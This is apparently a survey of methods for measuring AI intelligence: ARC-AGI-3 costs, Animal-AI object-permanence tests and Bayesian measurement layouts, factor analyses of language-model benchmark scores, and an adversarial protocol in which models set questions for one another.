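GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $26,000 in the standard setup and $19,000 in the provider's own. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. Even if the cheaper run had covered all of the roughly 150 games planned for the benchmark, it would have cost about $125 per game, several times what a person was paid. Chollet's formula does not include money, time or energy, though he suggests testers could add them.

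Astra did much better when ARC Prize counted actions. With the provider's setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The designers look for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", and have had to replace them twice as machines improved, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warned would happen. Because they built each version around things that machines could not yet do, scores from different versions can't be put on a single scale.

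### Measuring what a trained model already knows

A serious objection to Chollet's measure is that nobody can tell how much a trained model already knows about a task. The training data may include many games and puzzles like ARC's, and Chollet's formula counts everything relevant that the model learned from them as priors, because the model has it before the test begins. The published results don't show whether Astra took few actions in the games because its training had supplied most of what it needed or because it is an extraordinarily efficient learner.

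Chollet's own rules make the problem worse. He wrote in 2019 that AI systems with more extensive priors than a test assumes should not take that test. Taken strictly, this would exclude every large language model and might exclude most adults, since the 500 human players had decades of experience, which for many presumably included video games.

One reply is that a tester can limit priors without measuring them. The formula counts only knowledge that is relevant to the task, so knowing French history doesn't lower a model's score. If the games are new and private, developers can't build in their solutions. This works to the extent that the new games differ from anything in the training data, which is hard to check when companies don't publish the data.

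Another reply is to test systems whose priors and experience people can inspect. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch on ARC puzzles in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set and 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for rules using hand-written versions of the core-knowledge priors, which anyone can read. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. In both cases the developers knew what kind of puzzle to expect, so some of the credit for the scores belongs to them, but outsiders can see what they built in.

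The measure is therefore practical for comparing simple learners that start from scratch and train on the same data. For the large models that most people want to assess, an ARC score is better evidence of skill at unfamiliar puzzles than of efficient learning.

### Minds with other priors

The choice of human priors also disadvantages minds that start with different ones. A program that manages a telephone network has no use for the assumption that things affect one another only by touching. Given the red and blue puzzle, it might leave red at the edge of the row, and the test would mark that answer wrong. The program might still learn new facts about networks from fewer examples than any person would need.

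Chollet partly answers this by arguing that the priors are not especially human. Evolution is slow to encode knowledge in genes, so whatever infants are born with is probably ancient, and people share much of it with other species, particularly other primates. A crow may well tell small quantities apart and expect objects to persist. It would still fail ARC, because it has no way to fill in a grid of ten colours, but a tester could give it a version that uses the same priors with different equipment.

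This doesn't help the telephone program, and Chollet accepts that his test excludes such minds. He doesn't deny that an intelligence very unlike ours could exist or be valuable, but says any measure of it would need its own scope. Someone could write a set of network puzzles, list the priors the puzzles rely on and apply the same formula. But a score of 1.5 on those puzzles would not mean the same as a person's 1.5 on ARC, because the testers would have chosen the two sets of tasks, and the values assigned to them, separately.

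Language models share some human priors and may lack others. A model that receives an ARC grid as lines of text has to work out that a cell touches the one below it, which a person sees immediately. Although the model has read far more than any person, it may therefore start with less knowledge of geometry than a child.

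## Tests from animal cognition used on artificial agents

Chollet thinks people share many of their inborn assumptions with other animals. Researchers can already test for several of these assumptions without giving instructions. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) argues that AI researchers should borrow these methods, because people who study animals have long had to guard against overestimating or underestimating their subjects' abilities.

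The standard example of crediting an animal with too much ability is Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. His owner was unconsciously giving him cues to the right answers. Researchers made the opposite mistake when they tested dogs for object permanence. An experimenter hid a treat in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the treat there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to look behind the screen, and researchers concluded that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container had distracted the dogs, so they followed it instead of the treat. Other tests now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

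The usual safeguard is a control condition, a version of the test for which the competing explanations predict different results. When Hans's questioner doesn't know the answer, Hans will still get it right if he can add, but not if he is reading cues.

### An arena with food in it

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena for running animal cognition experiments on artificial agents. The agent is a ball on a fenced square floor 40 times as wide as the ball. Coloured spheres represent food. A green sphere earns points and ends the trial, a yellow one earns points without ending it, and a red one deducts points and ends it. The score also falls steadily with time. Experimenters can add walls, ramps, tunnels, blocks that the agent can push, and red "lava" that ends the trial.

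The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, took place in the arena. Developers received the arena and every type of object in it, but not the tests, so most of the problems were new to both them and their programs. Most entries used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error.

One group of tests concerns food that has gone out of sight. *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues, 2022) adapts several of these from animal research. In one of the original tests, an experimenter hides food under one of three cups and lets an ape lift a single cup. In the version for agents, the agent watches a green sphere drop behind one of three walls and then has to climb a ramp to reach it. An agent that climbs the wrong ramp can't come back, so it can't search the hiding places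 one by one.

An agent might fail this test because it forgot the food or because it is bad at ramps. The control versions therefore keep the ramps but leave the food in view, by making the walls transparent or removing them. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) used 359 tests of this kind with hidden food and 239 with visible food.

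An agent might also pass by simply going to the place where it last saw the food. Another test, originally for day-old chicks, rules this out. The food rolls away, the lights go out, and while it is dark the food turns aside and ends up behind a screen. When the lights come back on, there is only one place where it could be, and an agent that heads for where it last saw the food runs into lava. These are the results to expect from four kinds of agent:

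| Agent | Three walls, food visible | Three walls, food hidden | Chick test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that hidden food still exists | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Ignores food it can't see | Passes | Passes one time in three, by luck | Passes only by luck |
| Goes to where it last saw food | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Knows that hidden food still exists, but can't climb ramps | Fails | Fails | Passes |

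The hidden-food test alone can't distinguish the first agent from the third. The same problem arose with the program that passed a test of number by comparing how dark two boards were.

A researcher can also write a program that behaves as the simpler explanation predicts and see how well it scores. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared two learning agents with children, with agents that moved at random, and with agents that followed hand-written rules of thumb. The children did well on both the hidden-food tests and the controls, while the learning agents had mixed results.

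### Fifty-two children and thirty programs

Voudouris and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, gave 40 of the competition's tests, four from each of ten levels, to children aged six to ten. The children played them at home as an online game, after watching a two-minute video, and could practise first for as long as they liked.

The team excluded seven of the 59 children who finished, for failing the simplest tests. The same rule removed 24 of the 54 competition programs with complete results, because they could not reach food in an open arena. Removing these weak performers made the comparison more favourable to the programs.

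The children earned an average of 61 per cent of the available points and the programs 34 per cent. Voudouris and colleagues also calculated, for each level, the chance that a randomly chosen program would outscore a randomly chosen child, counting a tie as half:

| Level | What the agent has to do | Chance that the program scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reach food in the open | 35% |
| 2 | Choose the better of the foods in view | 43% |
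| 3 | Get around walls and over ramps | 3% |
| 4 | Avoid dangerous areas | 17% |
| 5 | Work out where unseen food must be | 13% |
| 6 | Repeat earlier tests with new colours and shapes | 10% |
| 7 | Keep going when the lights go out | 19% |
| 8 | Remember food that moved out of sight | 5% |
| 9 | Choose the larger number of foods | 14% |
| 10 | Use objects as tools | 25% |

The differences were statistically significant at every level except the first two. The programs' scores were closer to the children's again at level 10, mostly because the children also did badly there.

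The programs' errors are more informative than their average scores. The two best programs, ironbar and Trrrrr, kept crashing into a transparent barrier because the food was directly behind it. The programs also did much worse at walking to food in the open when the walls and floor were an unusual colour. Trrrrr solved a maze when the food was inside a Y-shaped fence, but failed when Trrrrr was inside the fence and the food was outside. Children coped much better with such changes, which suggests the programs had learned shortcuts tied to how things looked during training.

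The programs Ironbar and Trrrrr took two tests of waiting for a better reward. Ironbar passed the ordinary version and failed the one in which the lights kept going out, while Trrrrr did the reverse. With only one of the tests, one program would have seemed able to delay gratification and the other unable. The team concluded that probably neither has the general ability. The programs' overall scores differed by less than 0.2 percentage points, though they succeeded at quite different tasks.

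The children's results also show that a simulated test can require more than the ability it is meant to measure. Human infants can solve a simple string-pulling problem at about 42 weeks, yet most of these children failed the arena's version. The arena has no action for pulling, and the hook is so large that a player can't see all of it at once. Scores didn't clearly improve with age, and experience with video games seemed to explain the differences between children better. If the interface can make a ten-year-old fail this task, it could also cause some of the programs' failures.

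The comparison was unequal in other ways. The children had twice as much time per test, because adults in a pilot study couldn't finish within the programs' limits. The children could also learn from one test to the next. The programs received their own speed as numbers, which may explain why the best two beat the average child on several tests with the lights out. The researchers ordered the levels by their view of what is difficult, which they call "somewhat arbitrary and anthropocentric". Only the children's scores fell steadily from level to level.

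### Working backwards from failures to abilities

A person can compare a few control conditions by eye, but not thousands of tests that differ in a dozen ways. Burden and colleagues turned the reasoning behind such comparisons into a calculation they call a measurement layout. The researcher records the relevant features of every test, such as the distance to the food and how long it stays hidden, then specifies which ability each feature requires and how the abilities combine. Bayesian inference then estimates the abilities that best account for one agent's successes and failures, updating the probability of each explanation as results come in.

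A small example shows the logic. Suppose navigation and memory can each be good or poor. An agent with good navigation reaches distant food 90 per cent of the time, and one with poor navigation 20 per cent. Memory has the same effect on finding hidden food. A test that needs both abilities multiplies the two chances, so an agent that is good at both passes it 81 per cent of the time. All four combinations start out equally likely, and then three results come in:

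| Navigation and memory | After failing with distant, hidden food | After passing with distant, visible food | After failing with nearby, hidden food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 7% | 14% | 2% |
| Good navigation, poor memory | 29% | 58% | 76% |
| Poor navigation, good memory | 29% | 13% | 2% |
| Both poor | 34% | 15% | 20% |

The first failure doesn't show which ability is to blame, but the other two results suggest that it is memory. The calculation also gives the agent about a 75 per cent chance of passing the next test with distant, visible food, and about a 23 per cent chance of passing the next with nearby, hidden food. A prediction based on its average so far, one success in three, would be the same for both tests.

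In the real method, an ability is a number on the same scale as the demand it meets. For navigation the formula is

P = σ(ability − distance · (1 + behind/2) + side bias)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), and "behind" is 0 for food in front of the agent, 0.5 for food to one side and 1 for food behind it. The side bias captures a habit of turning left or right. With no bias and an ability of 3, the agent's chance of reaching food 2 units in front of it is 73 per cent. If the same food is behind it, the distance counts as 3 units and the chance is 50 per cent.

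This gives a unit that doesn't depend on human performance. It also doesn't depend on a population of test-takers, as factor analysis and item response theory do. *Beyond the high score* (2025), which uses measurement layouts to study cooperation in groups of agents, explains that, unlike in item response theory, the demands of each test are known in advance, so the model doesn't have to infer them from who passed. Adding a new agent therefore can't change the scores of the others.

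Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 programs from the competition, using 69 simple tests. For programs that passed between 20 and 70 per cent of the tests, the method predicted results on new tests better than the program's average did. The individual profiles are less certain. The team infers that a program called Thursday, which passed 30 per cent of the tests, navigates much better than one called MadStorks, which passed 28 per cent, but that Thursday has a strong bias to the right. The navigation estimates were 0.71 for Thursday and 0.39 for MadStorks on a scale that goes up to 5.3, but their standard deviations were 0.50 and 0.33, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

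### A blind test with known answers

Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition programs, so the researchers split into two teams to check the method. One team invented 30 agents with specified strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on the object-permanence tests. The other team knew the tests but not the agents, and tried to recover those strengths and weaknesses with a measurement layout covering seven abilities.

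The second team described about 75 per cent of the agents correctly. It was especially good at identifying agents that had object permanence but also one specific weakness, such as falling into lava. The typical errors (root mean square), with each ability on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Ability | All 30 agents | 13 agents designed using only features in the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
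| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Avoiding lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Using platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Climbing ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

An error of 0.28 is large. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.29 if the true values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, though it would have done worse here because many of the invented agents had abilities near the top of the scale. The estimates of object permanence were much better when the layout included everything that affected the agent, which won't often be true of a real system.

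The method can go wrong when the layout leaves out a factor that affects the agent's performance. One invented agent had object permanence only in the three-wall tests. The layout didn't include the type of test, so the agent's failures in other tests were attributed to a lack of object permanence and trouble with platforms. Another agent usually failed when the object hiding the food was bright green. The second team had left colour out, and concluded that the agent had a slight problem with lava.

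The most serious failure involved two "fraudsters", agents that always went to where they had last seen the food. The layout gave both nearly perfect scores for object permanence. The chick test exposes this strategy, but it made up only 36 of the 586 tests that required object permanence. An animal researcher would treat repeated failure on those 36 as decisive, but in the calculation it counted as a little bad luck among hundreds of successes. Burden and colleagues suggest giving such tests more weight, which would help, but only with simpler explanations that somebody has already thought of.

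### Language models in the arena and in a maze

*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) used the 40 tests the children took to test three language models that could also process images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received a picture of the arena and replied with short commands, such as to turn 90 degrees or go forward ten steps. The models reached the food in some tests from the first two levels but rarely in later ones. The children did better at every level. Adding a worked example to the instructions made no clear difference overall.

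These results can't show whether the models lacked object permanence. A model saw nothing while carrying out a command, so it could miss food at its side when it turned all the way around. The models often slightly overshot the food, and to save money the team allowed at most 30 sets of commands per test. The models also failed many of the tests with food in plain view, so their failures with hidden food could have the same cause. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of steering may have outweighed the cognitive difficulty of some tests. All three models date from the first half of 2024. Newer ones have completed nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions, so they would probably do much better in the arena.

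*Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?* (Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared mice, people and AI systems in versions of the same maze. The ten mice, from an earlier experiment, had run in complete darkness, so the 17 people could see only a step or two ahead in their virtual maze. In an hour, the mice collected an average of 18.6 rewards and the people 16.4. Some people followed the walls, a trick they already knew for solving mazes, and it slowed them down.

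A small Q-learning network and OpenAI's language model o1-mini collected no rewards when they were told only what was directly around them. Guimarães and colleagues then also gave them their coordinates and direction, as a substitute for an animal's sense of how far it has travelled. The network found the best route after 100,000 steps, which took about a minute. The language model collected a few rewards in 600 steps, fewer than the average mouse or person, and the run took about seven hours and cost $15. The network learned in less time than the mice but needed more steps. The coordinates also gave both artificial agents information that the mice had to work out for themselves.

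Measurement layouts have had mixed success with language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) used them to explain how language-model agents behave in simulated social situations where the participants' interests partly conflict. The layouts predicted new scores about as well as linear regression and worse than XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. A layout is easier to interpret than many combined decision trees, but if it predicts less well, there is less reason to believe that the abilities in it cause success.

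### What the tests assume

Researchers who design animal tests assume that the subject wants something, can sense it and can move towards it. This is a safe assumption for a hungry crow, but with a program they have to check it first, so an arena for programs needs a level that tests whether they can reach food in the open.

Even when a system can take the tests, they may not place the same demands on it as on an animal. Burden and colleagues measure the demand on memory by how many seconds the food stays hidden, which suits an animal whose memory fades. But the language models in Mecattaf's study could still access every earlier picture from the trial, so a few more seconds might have made no difference. The arena also can't reveal abilities that no foraging animal needs, such as comparing any two sentences in several novels.

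Human psychology still has some influence on the list of abilities, since object permanence became a research subject through Jean Piaget's studies of infants. The tasks and units depend much less on humans, though the units do depend on the researcher's assumptions. The layout measures object permanence in seconds multiplied by hiding places, so two places for four seconds and four places for two seconds count as equally demanding, which may be true of only some agents.

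Data from one agent can't verify all of these assumptions. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* points out that if an agent does worse on tests of one ability, it may have less of that ability, or the ability may matter more to success than its weight in the model reflects. The study makes the calculation possible by giving every ability the same weight, but this doesn't show that the weights are right. Testing many agents would help estimate the weights, but the method would then depend on a population again.

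Good tests also take a lot of work to build, because researchers must decide which simpler explanations to rule out, design a control for each one and specify how the abilities combine. Once an experiment exists in the arena, a computer can easily generate thousands of variations, and the Animal-AI library has more than 12,000 tests of object permanence alone. Researchers have since used language models to rate the demands of existing test questions automatically, which saves much of the annotation work but doesn't supply a missing control.

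## Abilities inferred from comparing many AI models

A researcher building a measurement layout must specify in advance what every test demands. Factor analysis needs only a table of scores from many varied test-takers. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo objected in 2012 that machines had no standard population. Developers have since released thousands of language models, and several groups have treated these as the population, much as psychologists treat people.

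### Factors in benchmark scores

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) published the first analysis of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a standard set of tests for comparing models. Three factors accounted for about 82 per cent of the variance. They named these factors comprehension (33 per cent), language modelling (predicting the next piece of text; 31 per cent) and reasoning (17 per cent).

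The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index of fit for which researchers usually want at least 0.95. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also notes that the fit falls below what social scientists normally accept. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with only 29 models. A second method that copes better with small samples grouped the tasks similarly.

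The factors may partly reflect how developers train models. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). If developers had trained every model this way, the two abilities might not have separated so clearly.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared a much larger sample of 591 models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor explained 66 per cent of the variance, against 40 to 50 per cent in people. Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory but found only one, which combined reading with specialised knowledge.

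This general factor is probably strong partly because of the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 came from a single multiple-choice benchmark, so a model that handled the format badly would do badly on all nine. None of the 12 tested spatial ability or short-term memory. Ilić and Gignac point out in reply that even the verbal parts of human intelligence tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. They also suggest that the AI tests contain less random error than human ones because they are longer. The six shortest AI tests correlated at 0.63, so length explains only part of the difference.

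*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance. The paper treats this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

These studies need no human test-takers, but people still choose the tests and name the factors, and the naming can be loose. In the HellaSwag test, for example, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. Burnell and colleagues labelled the test domain knowledge, although it grouped with comprehension in their results, and Ilić and Gignac classified it as fluid reasoning.

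### Models with common ancestors

The factors also depend on which models are in the sample. Suppose four unrelated models take a mathematics test and a history test. Model A scores 60 in mathematics and 40 in history, B scores 40 and 60, C scores 40 in both, and D scores 60 in both. The mathematics and history scores are uncorrelated across these four models.

The table shows the effect of some of the developers each releasing three more versions of their model with identical scores. The last column gives the share of the variance accounted for by the first component in a principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. The first component is the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variance. With two tests, its share can't be less than 50 per cent.

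| Models in the sample | Correlation between the tests | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 0 | 50% |
| The same, plus three more versions each of C and D | 0.6 | 80% |
| The same, plus three more versions each of A and B | −0.6 | 80% |

A general factor appears in the second row because most of the models are either good at both subjects or bad at both. In the third row, the component contrasts the two subjects, as if skill in one came at the expense of the other. Removing the extra versions would make either pattern disappear, even though those versions can't do anything that the original four models couldn't.

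Language models in a sample are often near-copies of one another. Human samples rarely have this problem, since two people chosen at random are only distantly related. Anyone can download an open model, train it a little further and publish the result under a new name. Even models from rival companies learn from much of the same text. In Burnell's sample, 17 of the 29 models came from just two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, and many were the same design in different sizes or from different months.

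Ilić and Gignac tried to remove closely related models from their sample. They started with 3,862 models and removed those with nearly identical results. They then treated two models as duplicates if they had the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and if 20 or fewer single-character changes would turn one name into the other. Their findings were very similar before and after this last step, which is reassuring, but names are a poor guide to ancestry. Two descendants of one model could both stay in the sample if their names were different enough, and two unrelated models of the same size would count as duplicates if their names were short.

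A better approach is to record which starting model each model was built from and adjust for it. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* does this for more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks. After the adjustment, it finds three capabilities, with general problem solving contributing to instruction following, which contributes to mathematical reasoning. The adjustment covers only shared starting models, so two starting models trained on the same web pages would still be treated as unrelated.

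The population of models also changes much faster than a human one, so a factor found in one year's models may not describe the next year's. Three months after Ilić and Gignac downloaded their data, about a tenth of the models they had kept up to that point were gone from the website. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that language models don't meet the assumptions of factor analysis. That seems too strict for summarising one table of scores, but it is a fair warning to anyone drawing conclusions about language models in general.

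### The rise and fall of a general factor

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) studies the changing population of AI models. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but 58 per cent of the scores are missing because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and early models were never tested on newer ones. Only 19 models have scores on all five main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. Across these 19 models, the first component explains 90 per cent of the variance.

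Some of that figure reflects progress. Newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, so their scores on different benchmarks rise together. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate among children aged 4 to 14 for the same reason, because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the first component still explained 77 per cent and every correlation was still positive, so release dates don't fully explain the general factor.

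Krakauer also divided the models into four periods. The first two columns of results leave out the science benchmark, which many older models were never tested on.

| Period | Models | First component, four benchmarks | First component, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | Not reported |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 77% (7 models) |
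| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | Not reported |

According to Krakauer, the general factor was strongest when every laboratory was taking the same approach of building bigger models and training them on more data. It then weakened as laboratories began to specialise, for example in programming or in models that reason at length before answering.

The samples are too small to establish that the general factor's strength changed between periods. With three models, the first component must explain at least half the variance whatever the scores are, and Krakauer accepts that the last period allows no statistical test. The fall from 92 to 77 per cent compares seven models with seven others. With seven unrelated models, a correlation of 0.9 between two tests has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.99. Krakauer shows that a general factor exists within each of the two middle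 periods, but not that its strength differed between them.

Even if the fall is real, specialisation may not be the cause. Average scores rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two middle periods. As models approach full marks, the real differences between them shrink and random error makes up more of the remaining variation in scores. Suppose two tests measure the same ability, each with a random error of 4 points. They will correlate at 0.93 if the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, but at only 0.61 if that standard deviation falls to 5 points. Krakauer notes that a benchmark loses its power to tell models apart when scores bunch at the top, but doesn't test whether this explains the fall.

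Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the general component and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer reads as evidence of trade-offs between abilities. But subtracting a component that weights all the tests almost equally would produce about this average even without trade-offs. If a model does better in one subject than its overall level suggests, it must do worse in others, because that level is an average of them all. With five equally weighted tests and equal leftover variances, the average correlation has to be −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, and school mathematics with programming.

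Krakauer's explanation relies heavily on tool use. Newer models can run code and search the web, so on this view general ability has come to depend less on carrying out procedures and more on applying knowledge. The main evidence is that the weights of the general component shifted by an angle of 6.4 degrees when one model, DeepSeek V3, entered the sample. The cosine of that angle is 0.994, where 1 would mean no change. Dropping DeepSeek V3 from the full sample moves the weights by 5.6 degrees, so this one model accounts for much of the apparent trend.

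The explanation has another gap. As Krakauer says, developers designed these benchmarks for models without tools, so the scores can't directly show what tools do. Krakauer's broader point is still a good one. Testing a model without its usual tools is a little like forbidding a literate person to write anything down, and such benchmarks will probably become less informative as more models rely on tools. Researchers could test the same models with and without tools to find out how tools affect the general factor.

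### What a general factor would mean

A general factor is a pattern in a table of scores, and several different causes can produce it. Krakauer separates this statistical pattern from the claim that a single capacity inside each test-taker causes it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that overlap between tests is enough to produce the pattern. Suppose each mind has 100 small, unrelated processes, and each test draws on a random 70 of them. Any two tests will share about 49 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 49/70, or 0.7, even though these minds have no general ability. The average correlation Ilić and Gignac found is close to this.

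How much a developer spent on training is also an obvious common cause of a language model's scores on different tests. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and the gains were largest among small models. Ilić and Gignac suggest that models may share an underlying efficiency in processing information, but leave open whether the factor represents intelligence or "artificial achievement", meaning what a model has learned in training. Their tests can't distinguish the two, because the training data may have included similar questions.

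Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that all minds lie on a single line from less to more intelligent. They call an intelligence "strange" if its abilities don't follow familiar patterns, either because it is far better than people in some areas and far worse in others, or because it combines insight with mistakes few people would make. They think AI is likely to be strange in this sense.

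Some researchers define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but argue that there is no neutral way to sort all possible goals and environments into types or decide how much each should count. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another equally plausible formula gives it a very different score. Leaving out vision, for example, would ignore a large part of human thinking, while including it raises the question of what vision has in common with verbal puzzles.

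If AI is strange in this sense, a silly mistake on an easy question doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, though it is still evidence about how far to trust the system on similar questions. Similarly, a good IQ score doesn't show that a system can do anything beyond IQ tests, as Sanghi and Dowe's program illustrates.

The strong general factor seems at first to answer Chilson and Schwitzgebel. If all 12 of Ilić and Gignac's tests correlated with each other at exactly 0.73, models' totals on any six would correlate at about 0.94 with their totals on the other six. Formulas that weighted the tests differently would then produce nearly the same ranking.

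But this holds only for comparisons among models like those in the sample, on tests like those in the battery. The general factor reflects only differences between models. If every language model were very bad at tracking hidden objects, the factor would be just as strong, and the models would still be very strange compared with a crow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore more convincing for comparing different kinds of mind than for choosing between two chatbots.

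In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality directly instead of looking for intelligence behind the scores. They say most AI testing assumes that systems should handle many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks is the right one, and that success comes from a real underlying property called intelligence. They argue that only the first assumption is necessary. In their example, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains a robot on all three games without assuming that any "athletic intelligence" exists, and that robot does well. The example shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without believing in a general factor, although the paper only stipulates how well each robot plays.

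They also compare models' results on the ARC puzzles with LMArena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer, and find different trends. This is a reason to doubt that puzzle scores predict everything users care about, but people's preferences also depend on things like tone and length.

The proposed measure has a more serious problem. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as average performance over a range of tasks, which depends on how a tester chooses and weights the tasks. They then define it as 1 divided by the spread of the characteristic curve, and cite the metric that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published in 2021. But their formula for the spread is different:

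spread² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h) dh

where ψ(h) is the characteristic curve, as in the 2021 metric, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the problems the system solves. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder gets a generality of 3.46. One that solves everything up to difficulty 4 gets 0.43, although it can do everything the first can and much more. The 2021 metric avoids this, since it gives both systems a spread of zero. Even with the older formula, measuring generality directly requires a difficulty rating for every task, which factor analysis does not.

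### Models that set questions for one another

All these studies rely on questions written by people, which stop being useful when every model gets them right. *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that examiners will struggle to write good questions for systems more capable than themselves. It proposes "adversarial psychometrics", in which models write the questions and earn points when those questions distinguish between other models.

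The simplest comparison would be a duel in which each model tries to stump the other, but a model could win with questions that don't test ability. It could ask what number it is thinking of, or it could multiply two large prime numbers and ask its opponent to recover them from the product, which is extremely hard for anyone who doesn't already know the answer.

The group's protocol, SepaRank, gives each question to several models at once. *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, the group's own summary, explains the steps. One model, the proposer, writes a question with two possible answers and commits to one of them in secret. Each of the other models on the panel, the solvers, then states how likely it thinks one of the answers is. If p is a solver's probability for answer 1, and y is 1 or 0 according to the answer the proposer chose, then

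proposer's reward = 4 · (variance of the solvers' values of p)

solver's loss = (p − y)²

Suppose five solvers give answer 1 probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The variance is 0.108, so the proposer earns 0.43. It would have earned nothing if all five had given the same probability. If the proposer committed to answer 1, each solver that gave 0.9 loses 0.01 and each that gave 0.2 loses 0.64. After each round, the protocol compares each model's reward and loss with those of the other models, averages the two results, and adds the average to the model's running total.

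The protocol scores solvers against the answer the proposer committed to, whether or not it is true, so no judge has to know the right answer. Questions can therefore have answers that nobody can check, but a solver is in effect predicting what the proposer chose.

Rewarding disagreement among solvers guards against questions that rely on the proposer's private information. If a proposer asks whether it is thinking of heads or tails, a sensible solver will say 0.5. If all the solvers do, the variance is zero and the question gets no reward. The same should happen with the prime numbers, because solvers that can't find the factors should all be equally unsure.

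This works only if the solvers' confidence matches their accuracy. If four solvers answer 0.5 and an overconfident one answers 1, the proposer scores 0.16 for a question that tests only overconfidence. GPT-4o mini, for example, chose the wrong side 40 per cent of the time while remaining confident, and its average loss of 0.388 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. The protocol can partly correct for this by choosing strong solvers more often as the game goes on.

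A proposer can also magnify small differences between solvers by asking whether ten separate statements are all true. A solver that is 95 per cent sure of each statement will put the chance at about 60 per cent, while one that is 99 per cent sure of each will put it at about 90 per cent. The group considers this a legitimate way to make a question harder, but did not see any model try it.

### Results, and the reward for lying

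Han and colleagues tested 11 models from five companies in ten games of 20 rounds, with five solvers on each panel. In one version, the proposer wrote a short computer program and committed to its output. In the other, it asked a question in ordinary language. To save money, the group set the models to reason as little as possible before answering.

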